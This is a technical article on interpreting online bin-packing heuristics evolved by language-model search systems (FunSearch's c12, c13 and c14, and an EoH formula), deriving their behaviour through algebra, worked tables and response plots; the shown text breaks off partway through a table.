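# Interpreting heuristics evolved by language models: what reading the code shows and what only experiments show

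## Online bin packing and the programs evolved for it

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. Factories face it when cutting parts from standard lengths of material, and data centres when assigning jobs to machines. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin, where it stays, before the next one arrives. Bin packing is NP-hard, and no known method solves every large instance exactly in reasonable time. In practice, people therefore use heuristics, which are quick rules that usually give good packings but do not guarantee the best one.

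For a long time, people either wrote heuristics for online bin packing by hand or had a computer assemble them from parts they had chosen. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes the heuristics and an automatic test selects among them. The resulting programs for online bin packing are short pieces of Python that use fewer bins than the standard rules on the kind of instance the search used. The FunSearch team calls its programs interpretable. Other researchers have since tried to work out what the programs do, with mixed success.

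### The three standard rules

Here s is the size of the arriving item, r is a bin's remaining capacity before the item goes in, and c is the capacity of an empty bin. The item fits if r is at least s, and placing it leaves a leftover of d = r − s. A leftover of zero is a perfect fit. A bin is old if it holds at least one item and new if it is empty.

FirstFit, BestFit and WorstFit open a new bin only when the item fits in none of the bins already open. Of the bins where the item fits, FirstFit chooses the one opened earliest, BestFit the one with the least remaining capacity, and WorstFit the one with the most. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025), the most detailed analysis of the evolved programs so far, reverses the descriptions of BestFit and WorstFit, saying that BestFit prioritizes bins by decreasing remaining space and WorstFit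 by increasing remaining space. This looks like a wording mistake, because the paper's own code scores bins in the usual way.

Suppose bins have capacity 100 and five items arrive with sizes 50, 60, 25, 25 and 40. The sizes add up to 200, so at least two bins are needed.

| Item | FirstFit | BestFit | WorstFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | opens bin 1, leaves 50 | opens bin 1, leaves 50 | opens bin 1, leaves 50 |
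| 60 | opens bin 2, leaves 40 | opens bin 2, leaves 40 | opens bin 2, leaves 40 |
| 25 | bin 1, leaves 25 | bin 2, leaves 15 | bin 1, leaves 25 |
| 25 | bin 1, leaves 0 | bin 1, leaves 25 | bin 2, leaves 15 |
| 40 | bin 2, leaves 0 | opens bin 3 | opens bin 3 |

BestFit makes its mistake at the third item, when it chooses the tighter bin and leaves a gap of 15 that none of the remaining items can fill. The last item, of size 40, then fits in neither bin. This example is weak evidence about which rule is better in general. If the 40 arrives third instead of last, BestFit fills bin 2 exactly and finishes with two bins, while FirstFit puts the 40 into bin 1 and needs three. All three simple rules can also fail on the same list. The American Mathematical Society gives an example with weights 4, 8, 7, 10, 3 and 8 and bins of capacity 20. Two bins are enough, but all three rules use more, even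 when the weights are first sorted from largest to smallest.

### How the skeleton uses a priority function

FunSearch does not write a whole packing program. A person writes the outer part, the skeleton, and it stays fixed throughout the search. The language model supplies only the priority function, which gives every available bin a score. (In the published bin-packing code this function has the name "heuristic"; in the code for other problems, and in Herrmann and Pallez, it is "priority".)

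The skeleton keeps an array of each bin's remaining capacity. For each item, it selects the bins where the item fits and passes the item's size and those bins' remaining capacities to the priority function, which returns one score per bin. It then puts the item into the bin with the highest score and subtracts the item's size from that bin's entry. After the last item, it counts the bins in use.

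BestFit takes one line in this format. It gives each bin the score −(r − s), the negative of the leftover space. When the first item of size 25 arrives in the example, the two bins in use have 50 and 40 left, and each empty bin has 100. The scores are −25, −15 and −75, so the item goes into bin 2. The skeleton finds the highest score with the maximum function from NumPy, a Python library, which returns the earlier bin if two tie. A priority function that gives every bin the same score is therefore FirstFit.

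The code that Romera-Paredes and colleagues print removes bins without enough room for the current item before calling the priority function. A bin's position in the array the function receives can therefore change from item to item as fuller bins drop out. For most scoring rules this matters only in ties, but it can change the scores in one of the evolved programs, c14, where a bin's score depends on the bin before it.

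It is less clear how many empty bins the array holds. The printed loop never opens a bin, so the empty ones must be there from the start, but a helper module outside the listing creates them. Another group's reimplementation gives indirect evidence. *Online demo*, from the documentation for LLM4AD, a software package for this kind of search, runs two priority functions on a training set of Weibull instances with 5,000 items each. The average is 2,088.6 bins with the BestFit score and exactly 5,000 when the sign is flipped so that the largest leftover scores highest. Since 5,000 bins means one per item, that implementation must score the empty bins along with the old ones and keep at least one empty bin per item. Herrmann and Pallez also assume that empty bins are always available.

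So an evolved priority function does more than rank the old bins. It can also open a new bin when an old one still has room, simply by giving the empty bin a higher score. None of the three standard rules ever does this. (WorstFit, in particular, is not the flipped score from the demo: it picks the emptiest of the old bins.)

### The search loop

The search starts from BestFit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues split the population of programs into separate groups, called islands, and give each island a copy of BestFit.

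1. FunSearch picks an island at random and draws two programs from it. Within the island, programs with identical scores on every training instance form a cluster. The system draws a cluster first, favouring high scores, and then a program within the cluster, favouring short ones.
2. It puts the two programs into a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, labelled as version 0 and version 1. The prompt ends with the heading of a version 2 that has no body.
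3. The language model writes the missing body. The FunSearch team used Codey, a code model built on Google's PaLM 2, without any further training on the problem.
4. An evaluator inserts the new function into the skeleton, runs it on the training instances and combines the results into one score, for example by taking the mean. It discards programs that crash, run too long or produce invalid packings.
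5. The surviving program goes into the island that its two parents came from.

Every four hours the system ranks the islands by their best programs, deletes all programs on the lower-ranked half, and restarts each of those islands from the best program of a randomly chosen surviving island. This keeps the search from producing only variations of one mediocre idea. The published results took on the order of a million samples from the language model.

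The loop favours short programs only within a cluster, where all programs score the same on every training instance, so program length works roughly as a tie-breaker. No step tests whether a person can follow a program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues give two reasons to expect readable code anyway: the search favours concise programs, and a language model trained on code that people wrote tends to produce code with similar traits. These reasons support only a tendency, and short code can still be hard to follow. The working part of c14 is three lines of arithmetic, yet it is much harder to follow than the list of eleven conditions in c12.

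### Three programs and their names

Most of the interpretive work concerns three programs. Herrmann and Pallez call the first two c12 and c14 and treat them as FunSearch's best heuristics for their respective item sizes. Sim and colleagues, who benchmarked evolved heuristics in 2025, call them FS1 and FSW. The third program comes from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), which Liu and colleagues published in 2024. Like FunSearch, EoH uses a language model to produce variants and a test to select among them, but it also evolves a plain-language description of each heuristic alongside the code.

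| Program | Also called | Item sizes | Bin capacity | Training instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c12 | FS1 | uniform, 20 to 100 | 150 | 20, with 120 items each |
| c14 | FSW | Weibull, shape 3.0, scale 45 | 100 | 5, with 5,000 items each |
| EoH heuristic | | Weibull, shape 3.0, scale 45 | 100 | the same 5 as c14 |

All sizes are whole numbers. The datasets also have several names. The training instances for c12 follow the settings of OR1, the first of four bin-packing sets in the OR-Library, a public collection of test problems. The OR datasets in the FunSearch paper therefore correspond to Uniform(20, 100) in Herrmann and Pallez.

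The two size distributions are more alike than they look. The average item is 60 in the uniform case and about 40 in the Weibull case, so a full bin holds two and a half items on average in both. Small items are also scarce in both. The uniform distribution has no items below 20. The Weibull distribution has a single hump and no such minimum, but a short calculation from its formula puts only about one item in twelve below 20. A leftover space smaller than 20 is therefore useless in the uniform case and hard to fill in the Weibull case.

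The FunSearch program readers are most likely to have seen is a different short heuristic, written for the OR data, which appears in the main text of the FunSearch paper with explanatory comments the team added by hand. The other discovered programs are in the supplement.

### The original results

Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured performance in excess bins: the number of bins used beyond a lower bound on the optimum, as a percentage of that bound. The bound assumes that all items are known in advance, so an online rule generally cannot reach it. Their figures from 2023 were:

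| Instances | FirstFit | BestFit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull 5k | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull 10k | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull 100k | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

FunSearch's advantage grows with the number of items per instance, which increases from OR1 to OR4 and again from Weibull 5k to Weibull 100k. An OR1 instance has 120 items and needs roughly 48 bins, so the gap between BestFit's 5.81% and FunSearch's 5.30% is about a quarter of a bin per instance. A Weibull instance with 5,000 items needs roughly 2,000 bins. BestFit uses about 80 more than that, and the FunSearch heuristic about 14 more. An explanation of why these programs work should therefore account for the number of items as well as their sizes.

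The Weibull result held across ten independent runs of the search. The heuristics averaged 0.44% excess bins on instances with 10,000 items, with a spread of 0.11 points, and every run produced a heuristic that beat both FirstFit and BestFit. But separate runs can produce different programs, so understanding c14 would not by itself show whether the other runs had found the same trick.

### Reading a program and predicting it

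Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the programs interpretable in the sense that they are "clearly easier to read and understand compared to a list of numbers". They also interpret the bin-packing programs, observing that several of the discovered heuristics put an item into the fullest available bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise tend to choose a bin that keeps more space free. This avoids small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill, like the gap of 15 in the five-item example.

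Herrmann and Pallez hold the programs to a stricter standard, taken from Kim and colleagues (2016), under which a method is interpretable if its users can "correctly and efficiently predict" its results. A readable program can fail this test. Anyone who knows Python can say which operation each line of c14 performs, and can work out with pencil and paper where it would put a given item. But this is running the program by hand, which the word "efficiently" excludes. Without that word, a large neural network would also pass the test, since with enough patience one could trace it in the same way.

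A heuristic's "result" can mean either the bin it chooses for the next item or the total number of bins it uses. BestFit's choices are completely predictable from its one-line score, but its total is harder to predict. Moving a single item in the list of five changed the total from three bins to two. Average totals are also hard to read from the code. Herrmann and Pallez cite a 1984 finding by Bentley and colleagues that FirstFit and BestFit are asymptotically optimal when item sizes are uniform between zero and at most half the bin capacity. Establishing this took mathematical analysis, even though both rules are among the simplest.

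Herrmann and Pallez ask whether someone looking at c12, c14 or the EoH heuristic could have predicted that it would beat BestFit overall. They found c12's performance relatively easy to interpret, but their answer for c14 and the EoH heuristic is no. A program's overall performance can be hard to predict even when its individual choices are easy to foresee, but c14's choices were obscure too. Herrmann and Pallez could follow its code up to the last step, which makes each bin's score depend on its neighbour's. To understand that step, they had to run the program and watch where it put the items. This took several rounds of experiments, some of them unproductive, and they judged the work no different from what a black box would have required.

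## What can be derived from the code alone

Deriving a program's behaviour from its code means working out on paper which bin scores highest for a given item and array of bins. For c12, this fully describes how it chooses a bin. For c14, it gives a full description up to the last of three lines, and a few proofs beyond that line.

### c12: eleven conditions, three zones

c12 scores each bin by its leftover and nothing else. Romera-Paredes and colleagues print it as a chain of eleven conditions, which amount to this table (three of the conditions cover the range from 16 to 21 and give the same score):

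| Leftover | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

In the lower half of the table, from a leftover of 8 upwards, the score rises with the leftover, so c12 gives a leftover of 18 a higher score than a leftover of 9. This never affects the choice of bin, because the array also holds empty bins. An empty bin has 150 units free and the largest item is 100, so an empty bin always leaves at least 50 and scores 0.99. A bin that would leave between 8 and 21 scores at most 0.98, so it is never chosen.

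Herrmann and Pallez reduce c12 to three zones, which they label "best fit", "never" and "first fit" in *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, their slides for a July 2025 talk. If any bin would have 7 or less capacity left after the item is placed, c12 picks one from the tightest band in the table. It never picks a bin that would have between 8 and 21 left. If there is no tight bin, it picks the first bin in the array that would have 22 or more left, because these bins all score 0.99 and the skeleton breaks ties by taking the earliest. Empty bins come after the old ones in the array, so this last rule opens a new bin only when no old bin qualifies.

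The label "best fit" is slightly inaccurate. Leftovers of 0, 1 and 2 all score 4, so a bin that would leave 2 is chosen over a perfect fit if it comes earlier in the array. Herrmann and Pallez point out the same kind of tie between leftovers of 4 and 5, and they also tested a smoothed version of c12 without the ties. They describe the required leftover as "below 7", but the code also accepts 7. Anyone can check these details by reading the code, which is the main advantage of this kind of evidence.

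Herrmann and Pallez add that one can delete ten lines of c12, those for leftovers up to 9, 12, 15, 18 and 20, without changing what it does. The condition for leftovers up to 21 has to stay, because with the others gone it catches everything from 8 to 21 and gives it 0.98. Without that condition, those bins would fall through to the final "else" and score 0.99 like the empty ones, turning c12 into FirstFit for every leftover above 7. So a score in the middle zone can be 0.9 or 0.97 without changing what c12 does, but it has to be below 0.99.

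The argument also uses two facts that are not in c12. The first is the range of item sizes, which matters because an item of 129 or more would leave a gap of at most 21 even in an empty bin. The second is that the skeleton always offers an empty bin. If it offered one only when no old bin had room, as in the three standard rules, the same eleven conditions would produce different choices. The middle of the table would then affect the result, and c12 would actually choose a gap of 18 over a gap of 9.

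A constructed example shows one item size in all three zones. Items of size 82, 70 and 96 arrive first. No two fit together in a bin of capacity 150, so each gets its own bin, leaving 68, 80 and 54. Then three items of size 50 arrive. Each cell gives the leftover and, after the colon, c12's score.

| Item | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Empty bin | c12 | BestFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first 50 | 18: 0.98 | 30: 0.99 | 4: 2 | 100: 0.99 | bin 3 | bin 3 |
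| second 50 | 18: 0.98 | 30: 0.99 | no room | 100: 0.99 | bin 2 | bin 1 |
| third 50 | 18: 0.98 | no room | no room | 100: 0.99 | new bin | bin 2 |

c12 ends with four bins and BestFit with three. But BestFit has closed bin 1 with a gap of 18, which no item of this distribution can fill, while c12 still has 68 units free there and 100 in its new bin. If the next item has size 68, c12 fills bin 1 exactly, BestFit opens a fourth bin, and the two are level.

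### A formula that still yields to algebra

Another FunSearch program for the same item sizes suggests that a heuristic written as a formula can also be understood from its code, without c12's if/then form. Romera-Paredes and colleagues print it as a simple alternative to c12 that performs slightly worse but still much better than FirstFit and BestFit. The slides by Herrmann and Pallez list it as c13 without analyzing it, but a few lines of algebra are enough to do so.

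For each bin, c13 computes

v = 1.56r − s − 4 ln r + 0.16

and replaces v with 0.56s wherever v is larger than s. It then returns the negative, so the bin with the lowest value wins.

Again the empty bin is the place to start. With r = 150, v comes to about 214 − s, which is larger than s for every item up to 107. An empty bin therefore always has the value 0.56s. An old bin beats it outright if v is below 0.56s, which rearranges to 1.56d < 4 ln r − 0.16. An old bin ties with it, and wins by standing earlier in the array, if its own v is larger than s. Every old bin between these two cases loses. For three item sizes, the boundaries in whole numbers are:

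| Item size | Takes a leftover of | Refuses | Otherwise takes the first bin that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 to 8 | 9 to 14 | 15 or more |
| 50 | 0 to 10 | 11 to 25 | 26 or more |
| 80 | 0 to 11 | 12 to 34 | 35 or more |

These are the same three zones as in c12, but their boundaries change with the size of the item. Within the tight zone, c13 is exactly BestFit, because v grows with r. The boundaries don't appear as numbers in the code, and it is hard to guess from the logarithm that they exist, but one can solve for them because the score depends only on s and r.

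The table also shows an apparent flaw in c13. For items of size 20, it accepts gaps of 15 to 19, which no later item can fill. This may partly explain why c13 does slightly worse than c12. To confirm this, we would need to know how often c13 creates such gaps and how much they worsen its results, which we can't derive from the algebra.

### c14 before its last line

c14, for Weibull items and bins of capacity 100, has three lines of arithmetic, which Herrmann and Pallez number 2 to 4 because the function's heading is line 1. Line 2 gives each bin the value

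f(r) = (r − c)²/s + r²/s² + r²/s³

The code uses the largest remaining capacity in the array in place of c. The two are equal as long as the array contains an empty bin.

The first term makes up most of f. The difference c − r is the amount a bin already holds, and the term is that amount squared and divided by the item size. For an item of size 30 and a bin with 60 left, it contributes 53.3 of a total of 57.5. The value f is therefore a rough measure of how full a bin is. It falls as r grows, except for a slight rise when the bin is nearly empty.

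Line 3, `score[bins > item] *= -1`, flips the sign of the score for every bin that has more room than the item needs. Only bins that the item would fill exactly keep a positive score, and among the other bins the emptiest now tends to score highest.

If the function ended here, it would take a perfect fit if there is one and otherwise open a new bin, as Herrmann and Pallez describe it. The one small exception would be old bins that are nearly empty. For an item of size 30, an old bin holding 6 units or less has a lower f than an empty bin and would get the item.

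This two-part rule would be a very bad heuristic. Leaving the exception aside, two items could share a bin only if their sizes added up to exactly 100, and a third could never join them. Every such pair must include an item of at least 50. By the Weibull formula, only about 26% of items are that large, so 100 items would form at most about 26 pairs and need at least 74 bins. An instance of 5,000 items would take about 3,700 bins, against about 2,080 for BestFit. c14's good performance must therefore come from line 4, or from what line 4 does with the lines before it, rather than from the part that is easy to read.

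### Line 4 and the order of the bins

Line 4, `score[1:] -= score[:-1]`, subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the array. The first bin has no predecessor, so its score does not change. NumPy computes all the differences from the old scores, so a change to one bin does not carry over to the next.

When neither a bin nor its predecessor is a perfect fit, both scores are negative after line 3, and the result of line 4 is

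f(r of the previous bin) − f(r of this bin)

A bin thus scores high if it is fairly empty and the bin before it is fairly full. Herrmann and Pallez also observe this, but in their view interpretation from the code alone ends at line 4.

The following example, which is constructed and not theirs, illustrates the difficulty. The capacity is 100 and the item has size 30. Three old bins have 80, 60 and 40 left, and two empty bins follow them. Line 2 gives f(40) = 121.8, f(60) = 57.5, f(80) = 20.7 and f(100) = 11.5. The final scores, rounded to whole numbers, depend on how the three old bins are arranged:

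| Order of the old bins | Bin with 80 | Bin with 60 | Bin with 40 | First empty bin | Second empty bin | The item goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 60, 40 | −21 | −37 | −64 | 110 | 0 | a new bin |
| 40, 80, 60 | 101 | −37 | −122 | 46 | 0 | the bin with 80 |
| 80, 40, 60 | −21 | 64 | −101 | 46 | 0 | the bin with 60 |

Every row has the same item and the same bins, but the order of the bins differs. BestFit would choose the bin with 40 left each time and WorstFit the bin with 80 left, but c14 makes three different choices. In these orders and the other three possible ones, c14 puts the item in whatever comes directly behind the bin with 40 left.

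A table of leftovers and their scores is enough to describe c12 and c13. No such table exists for c14, because the bin with 80 left scores −21 in one arrangement and 101 in another, for the same item. Predicting c14's choice requires the whole array in order, and ten old bins with different remaining capacities can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. The order depends on when c14 opened each bin, which depends on all the items so far and where c14 put them.

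A bin's neighbours also change from one item to the next, because the skeleton leaves out bins without enough room for the item. In the earlier order of 40, 80, 60, an item of size 30 goes to the bin with 80 left. If the item has size 50 instead, the skeleton leaves out the bin with 40 left, so the bin with 80 left no longer has a fuller bin before it, and c14 opens a new bin. The larger item therefore changes the choice partly by excluding a bin that it could not have entered.

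The code alone does not show that the order of the bins has much effect on the total number used, since the effects may average out over thousands of items. Finding out requires an experiment. The July 2025 slides by Herrmann and Pallez plot c14 next to a variant called c14_shuffle, presumably the same function with the bins in random order. The later paper leaves the variant out.

### What algebra still proves about c14

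Even with line 4 in place, some statements about c14 hold for every order of the bins. The most useful is that if the item exactly fills at least one bin, c14 chooses such a bin.

Suppose at least one bin fits the item perfectly, and consider the earliest such bin in the array. After line 3 its score is f(s), which is positive. The bin before it, if there is one, is not a perfect fit and has a negative score, so subtracting that score raises the perfect fit's score above f(s). If there is no bin before it, its score stays at f(s). A bin that is not a perfect fit ends with f of the previous bin minus its own f, or with a negative score if it is first or comes right after a perfect fit. In each case its score is lower than the largest f in the array. So if f is largest at r = s, no imperfect fit can score as high as the earliest perfect fit.

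It remains to check where f is largest. As a function of r, f is a sum of squares, so on the range from s to c its largest value must be at one of the two ends. Setting f(s) against f(c) and simplifying gives the condition

s²(c − s) ≥ (s + 1)(c + s)

With c = 100, it holds for every whole item size from 2 to 97. It fails for sizes 98 and 99, but the perfect fit is still chosen because f hardly varies over the two or three possible remaining capacities. For size 1, an empty bin has f = 20,000 and a perfect fit only 9,803, so the perfect fit can be passed over if it is first in the array. This rarely matters in practice, because by the Weibull formula only about one item in 27,000 has size 1.

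One part of c14's behaviour can therefore be derived from the code, as the three zones of c12 can. Herrmann and Pallez later summarise c14 in a rule of thumb that begins with perfect fits. That part is proved, but the rest, which concerns WorstFit and a threshold of about 20, is based on observation. Although c12 is more readable, it has no such guarantee for perfect fits, because it treats leftovers of 0 and 2 alike.

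We can also use algebra to narrow down when c14 opens a new bin. If no bin fits perfectly, the first empty bin behind the old ones scores f(r) − f(c), where r is the remaining capacity of the last old bin with room for the item. The other old bins do not affect this score. In the example, it is 110 when the last old bin has 40 left and 46 when it has 60 left. So a fairly full bin at the end of the row favours a new bin, even if there is ample room further forward. Whether c14 chooses the new bin still depends on the pairs of neighbours among the old bins, as the second and third rows of the table show.

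### The second empty bin

Line 4 also affects where an item goes when none of the old bins has room. In that case, the skeleton passes only empty bins to c14, and after line 3 they all have the same score, −f(c). Line 4 leaves the first bin at −f(c), because it has no predecessor, and raises the others to 0. The skeleton picks the earliest bin with the highest score, so the item goes into the second empty bin.

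If all the bins are in the array from the start, the first item goes into the second bin, and the first bin remains empty. From then on, that empty bin is always first in the array and always scores −f(c), while at least one empty bin at the other end scores 0. The heuristic therefore never chooses it, except when an item has size 100 and fills an empty bin exactly.

The idle bin does not worsen the result, because the skeleton by Romera-Paredes and colleagues counts only the bins in use. It also hardly affects the other bins. In the example above, an extra empty bin at the front would raise the score of the first of the original bins by 11.5, without changing any of the three outcomes.

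The case shows how much c14 depends on the skeleton around it. If the skeleton kept only one empty bin in the array, c14 would have no second one to choose. If the skeleton scored all the bins first and then discarded those without room, c14 would compare different neighbours and make different choices. c12 would choose the same bins under either arrangement, because each of its scores depends on one bin alone. Anyone trying to reproduce the published results with a new implementation of c14 has to copy these details of the skeleton as well as c14's three lines.

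### One decision and many

Given the item and the array, a derivation settles c14's next choice. A proof, such as the one about perfect fits, covers every array, including those that no test run would ever produce. Neither a derivation nor a proof shows which arrays come up, or how often. c14 always takes a perfect fit when there is one, but the share of items that have one depends on how many old bins are open and how much room they have. Likewise, the formula for line 4 favours an emptier bin behind a fuller one, but c14's earlier choices determine which bins become neighbours. In the constructed example, each of the three outcomes follows with certainty from its row, but the code doesn't show which row is typical after 5,000 items.

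## Plotting the score and finding hidden thresholds

When a formula is hard to follow, plotting it can help. A response plot shows the score for a fixed item size s as a bin's remaining capacity r varies from s to the full capacity c. If the score depends only on s and r, this curve determines every choice the heuristic can make for items of that size, because each item goes to the available bin with the highest score.

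Such plots are easy to misread because only the order of the heights matters. Herrmann and Pallez draw c12's score on a nonlinear vertical axis. On a linear axis from 0 to 4, the scores 0.98 and 0.99 would look the same, but that 0.01 gap is why c12 never leaves between 8 and 21 units in a bin.

### The height of the empty bin

The most informative point on the curve is its right-hand end, where r = c and the bin is empty. An empty bin is always available, so a partly filled bin with a lower score never gets the item. A horizontal line through this point therefore separates the bins the heuristic may use from those it never uses. If the curve dips below the line and comes back up, the heuristic has a threshold, whether or not the number appears in its code.

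This way of reading a score is older than FunSearch. *Policy Matrix Evolution for Generation of Heuristics* (Özcan and Parkes, 2011) uses a genetic algorithm to choose the scores directly, without a formula or language model. The heuristic is a table with one entry for each pair of item size and remaining capacity, and each column is the complete rule for one item size. To make the evolved tables readable, Özcan and Parkes rewrite every entry that scores below the empty bin as 1, since its exact value has no effect, and close the gaps between the other values.

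One of their best tables is for bins of capacity 20 and item sizes uniform from 5 to 10. These are its columns for sizes 6 and 7, turned on their side:

| Remaining capacity | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 20 (empty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item of size 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Item of size 7 | no room | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

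Both rows rule out leftovers of 1 to 4, which makes sense because these are exactly the gaps that no item in this distribution can fill. It is harder to explain why, for an item of size 6, a bin with 15 left scores as high as a perfect fit, while for an item of size 7 the heuristic prefers 13 to 15. Özcan and Parkes call this structure "spiky" and suggest, only as a hypothesis, that the spikes make items of different sizes interlock. Their best table fills bins to 98.4% on average, against 91.5% for BestFit, so the pattern as a whole clearly works, but even a complete picture of the heuristic's choices leaves open why they are good.

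### The curve of f in c14

For c14, Herrmann and Pallez plot f, the score after line 2, for items of size 20 and 50. Its derivative with respect to r is

2(r − c)/s + 2r/s² + 2r/s³

which is zero at

r = c/(1 + 1/s + 1/s²)

With c = 100, this is about 95 for s = 20 and 98 for s = 50. The curve falls up to that point and rises slightly after it:

| Item size | f where the item fits exactly | Lowest value of f | f for an empty bin |
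|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 321.1 | 24.9, at r = 95 | 26.3 |
| 50 | 51.0 | 4.0, at r = 98 | 4.1 |

Herrmann and Pallez call the turning point an inflexion point, but it is the minimum, since f is a parabola in r and has no inflexion. For an item of size 20, an old bin lies on the rising part only if it holds less than 5 units. By the Weibull formula, about one item in a thousand is that small, so such bins hardly ever occur. The July 2025 slides by Herrmann and Pallez treat f as non-increasing, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

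The plot confirms that f roughly measures how full a bin is. It can't show which bin c14 chooses, because line 4 then subtracts the score of the preceding bin. Adding a second axis for that bin's remaining capacity would give a surface showing the final score of every pair of neighbours, but the empty bin would no longer have a fixed height, because its score depends on the last old bin with room for the item. For an item of size 30, the best score among the empty bins can be anything from 0 to about 148, so the surface would have no fixed threshold to compare the other bins with.

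The plot still gave Herrmann and Pallez ideas. Since f falls almost everywhere, line 4 tends to favour emptier bins. This resembles WorstFit, so they compared the two heuristics' choices.

### The EoH formula in three parts

The EoH heuristic is better suited to this method, because it scores each bin without looking at its neighbours. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Heuristics*, give its code, which computes

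score = r/((e^d + 0.7)·e^d) + (s/r)·√d + (0.5 if r > 4s)

where d = r − s is the leftover. The code also adds 0.3 to every bin, which has no effect on the choice.

The first term rewards a tight fit, but its exponentials make it shrink so quickly that it matters only when the leftover is a few units. The second term multiplies the square root of the leftover by s/r, the share of the bin's remaining room that the item would take up. A larger leftover raises the square root but lowers the share. The third term is a bonus for bins with more than four times as much room as the item needs. At capacity 100, it can apply only to items smaller than 25.

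EoH also evolved a description of this heuristic in words, which Liu and colleagues intend as a high-level account of the idea, but it helps little. It lists a weighted average of the utilization ratio, a dynamic adjustment and an exponentially decaying factor, but omits which bins the heuristic prefers and when it opens a new one. The code doesn't contain a weighted average. One code comment is misleading because it describes the adjustment as a way "to penalize large bins", but the code adds 0.8 for the roomiest bins and 0.3 for the others, and the heuristic picks the bin with the highest score. The comment may be left over from an ancestor, since Liu and colleagues show snippets from earlier generations labelled as penalties for large bins.

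Herrmann and Pallez consider the formula less opaque than c14 for the same reason that it is easier to plot. They plot it for items of size 20 and 50, but conclude that it "remains largely hard to explain", particularly because of the condition r > 4s. They do not analyze it further.

### The leftovers it refuses

The algebra goes further, however. The following derivation is in neither their paper nor Liu and colleagues'. Evaluating the formula directly at whole-number leftovers confirms the derived boundaries.

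Take items of size 25 or more, so that there is no bonus, and leave the tight-fit term aside for now. That leaves

m(d) = s√d/(s + d)

Setting the derivative of m to zero gives s + d = 2d, so m is highest at d = s. When no bin offers a tight fit, the heuristic therefore favors a bin that would still have room for another item of the same size.

To find the threshold, compare an old bin that would leave d with an empty bin, which would leave D = c − s. Setting m(d) = m(D) and multiplying out gives

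(√d − √D)(s − √(dD)) = 0

Either the two leftovers are the same, or their product is s². The second case gives the threshold:

d = s²/(c − s)

For s = 30 and c = 100, this is 900/70, or 12.9. An old bin that would leave 12 units loses to an empty bin, and one that would leave 13 beats it. The scores for this item size show how the terms combine:

| Leftover | Tight-fit term | (s/r)·√d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
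| 0 | 17.65 | 0 | 17.65 |
| 1 | 3.34 | 0.97 | 4.30 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.33 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| 13 | 0.00 | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| 60 | 0.00 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 70 (empty bin) | 0.00 | 2.51 | 2.51 |

The comparison line is at 2.51. Leftovers of 0 and 1 score far above it because of the tight-fit term, those from 2 to 12 score below it, and those of 13 or more score above it. As with c12, this makes three zones, and the heuristic refuses leftovers in the middle one.

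The table also shows why the threshold is hard to spot in a plot. The curve starts at 17.65 but stays between 1.65 and 2.74 from a leftover of 2 onwards, so the full plot looks like a steep drop followed by a nearly flat line. At a leftover of 12, the score is only 0.04 below the empty bin's score, a gap of about 0.2% of the graph's height.

For other item sizes, the boundaries at capacity 100 are:

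| Item size | Takes a tight leftover of | Refuses | Also takes | Likes best among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 or 1 | 2 to 8 | 9 or more | 25 |
| 30 | 0 or 1 | 2 to 12 | 13 or more | 30 |
| 35 | 0 or 1 | 2 to 18 | 19 or more | 35 |
| 40 | 0 or 1 | 2 to 26 | 27 or more | 40 |
| 45 | 0 or 1 | 2 to 36 | 37 or more | 45 |
| 50 | 0 or 1 | 2 or more | none | none |

The refused range grows quickly with the item. An item of size 40, about the average, can join an old bin only if it fits to within one unit or the bin holds no more than 33 units so far. At size 50, the threshold reaches 50, which is also what the item leaves in an empty bin, so the third zone disappears. From there on, the heuristic opens a new bin unless the fit is almost perfect. (For items of 90 or more, a leftover of 2 also counts as tight, but by the Weibull formula fewer than one item in 2,000 is that large.)

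In the third zone, the EoH heuristic follows none of the three standard rules. Two leftovers tie if their product is s², the square of the item size, so leftovers of 20 and 45 tie for an item of size 30. Between leftovers of 15 and 50, the heuristic picks 50, as WorstFit would, but between 20 and 60 it picks 20, as BestFit would. In both cases it picks the leftover that differs from 30 by the smaller factor, which is about 1.67 for 50 against 2 for 15, and 1.5 for 20 against 2 for 60.

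This threshold matters for item sizes from 25 to 49, which account for about 59% of items by the Weibull formula. Herrmann and Pallez plot only sizes 20 and 50, which both fall outside that range. At size 20, the bonus changes the result. At size 50, the curve no longer rises back above the empty bin's score before it reaches the empty bin. The choice of item sizes can therefore determine which thresholds are visible in a response plot.

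### What the bonus does to small items

For an item of size 20, a bin earns the bonus if it has more than 80 units left. This includes every empty bin, but few old ones, since an old bin with that much room must hold less than 20. In a constructed example, the item can go into any of five bins:

| Remaining capacity | Leftover | Score without the bonus | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
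| 40 | 20 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
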